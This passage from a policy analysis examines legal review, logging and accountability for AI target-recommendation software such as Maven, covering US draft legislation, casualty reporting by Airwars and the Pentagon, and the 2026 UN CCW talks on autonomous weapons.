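Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop or acquire, to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. States rarely publish these reviews, and it is often unclear whether software that only proposes targets needs one.

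The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software. Even for weapons, its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. Without a clear definition, it is hard to show that an officer or a programme fell below the standard.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop covered systems, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but that year the Pentagon had asked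 to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's draft addresses decision-support systems more directly. According to Hudson, it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Both proposals were committee drafts in mid-2026. A law combining them would require records for the kind of software that proposed the clinic as a target.

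A useful strike log would need to record the software version, the source and age of each record, what the reviewer opened, and how long the review took. Investigators could then tell whether the captain ignored a warning or never received one. But such a log could also create a moral crumple zone, because it records every click by the captain but not the general's demand for 1,000 targets a day. The log should therefore include the orders that set the pace and the number of staff available. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, should also be able to read it, since the army that made the mistake would otherwise control all the evidence.

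States must investigate serious violations, and Just Security points out that a credible allegation is enough to trigger this duty. Hudson's proposed "civilian stop rule" would go further. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the targeting system in comparable missions, allow an independent review and publicly explain the system's role. The idea comes from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has similarly recommended that armies retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

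Hudson's rule would have serious drawbacks in a large war. By his account, Maven supported almost all American strikes on Iran, so a suspension after the first day could have halted much of the campaign. The rule would also give an enemy good reason to invent atrocities. A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. After Minab, for instance, the military could have paused attacks on buildings whose records nobody had checked within the past year, while continuing to attack missile launchers in the open.

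The United States' best public record is its yearly report on civilian casualties, which Congress has required since 2018. Airwars often criticises these reports for errors and undercounting, but considers them a good example for other states, few of which publish anything similar. In the report on 2025, the United States accepts that its forces killed 80 civilians at Ras Isa port in Yemen, 68 at a detention centre and five in Sanaa. Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military.

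Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents during the same campaign. The 153 deaths the Pentagon accepted are about two-thirds of that total, but they came from only about a tenth as many incidents. Smaller strikes seem much more likely to be missing from the official record. The report also omits harm from declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria and from the attacks on alleged drug boats.

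A casualty report can show that a strike killed civilians, but readers can use it to check an accuracy claim only if it also identifies which strikes relied on software and why each mistake happened. The 2026 edition of the Pentagon's report will be a harder test because it should cover the Iran campaign. The Pentagon will have fewer people to prepare it after cuts to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and Airwars reports that other civilian-protection roles in the department have also lost funding.

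### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an "instrument", a deliberately vague word that could mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text good enough to start negotiations, although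 it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also describes two plans for the next steps. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028.

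The members met in Geneva in November and adopted neither plan in full. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

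The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss are partly right, since the experts can now work on an actual text. But a state that wants to avoid a treaty can still insist on voluntary guidelines in 2028.

The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, and says its president made this case to the UN Security Council on 24 November. Shany and Shereshevsky describe this standard as potentially revolutionary, because it could prohibit a weapon that follows the existing rules of war perfectly. They also note that agreement on it has been hard to reach. The captain in our case had control if that means only that a person approves each attack, but probably not if it means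 that the person has enough time and information to reach a different decision.

The experts did agree to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", in a way that results in loss of life. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated". The final text requires only that they operate together.

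Sari thinks this could cover much more than weapons. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review because it can pass information to an autonomous weapon. The chair of the talks maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones.

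On Sari's broad reading, states would have to review a platform like Maven if it could pass targets to autonomous drones. The description would still be hard to apply to the strike on the clinic, because a captain looked at the proposal for four minutes and a colonel gave the order.
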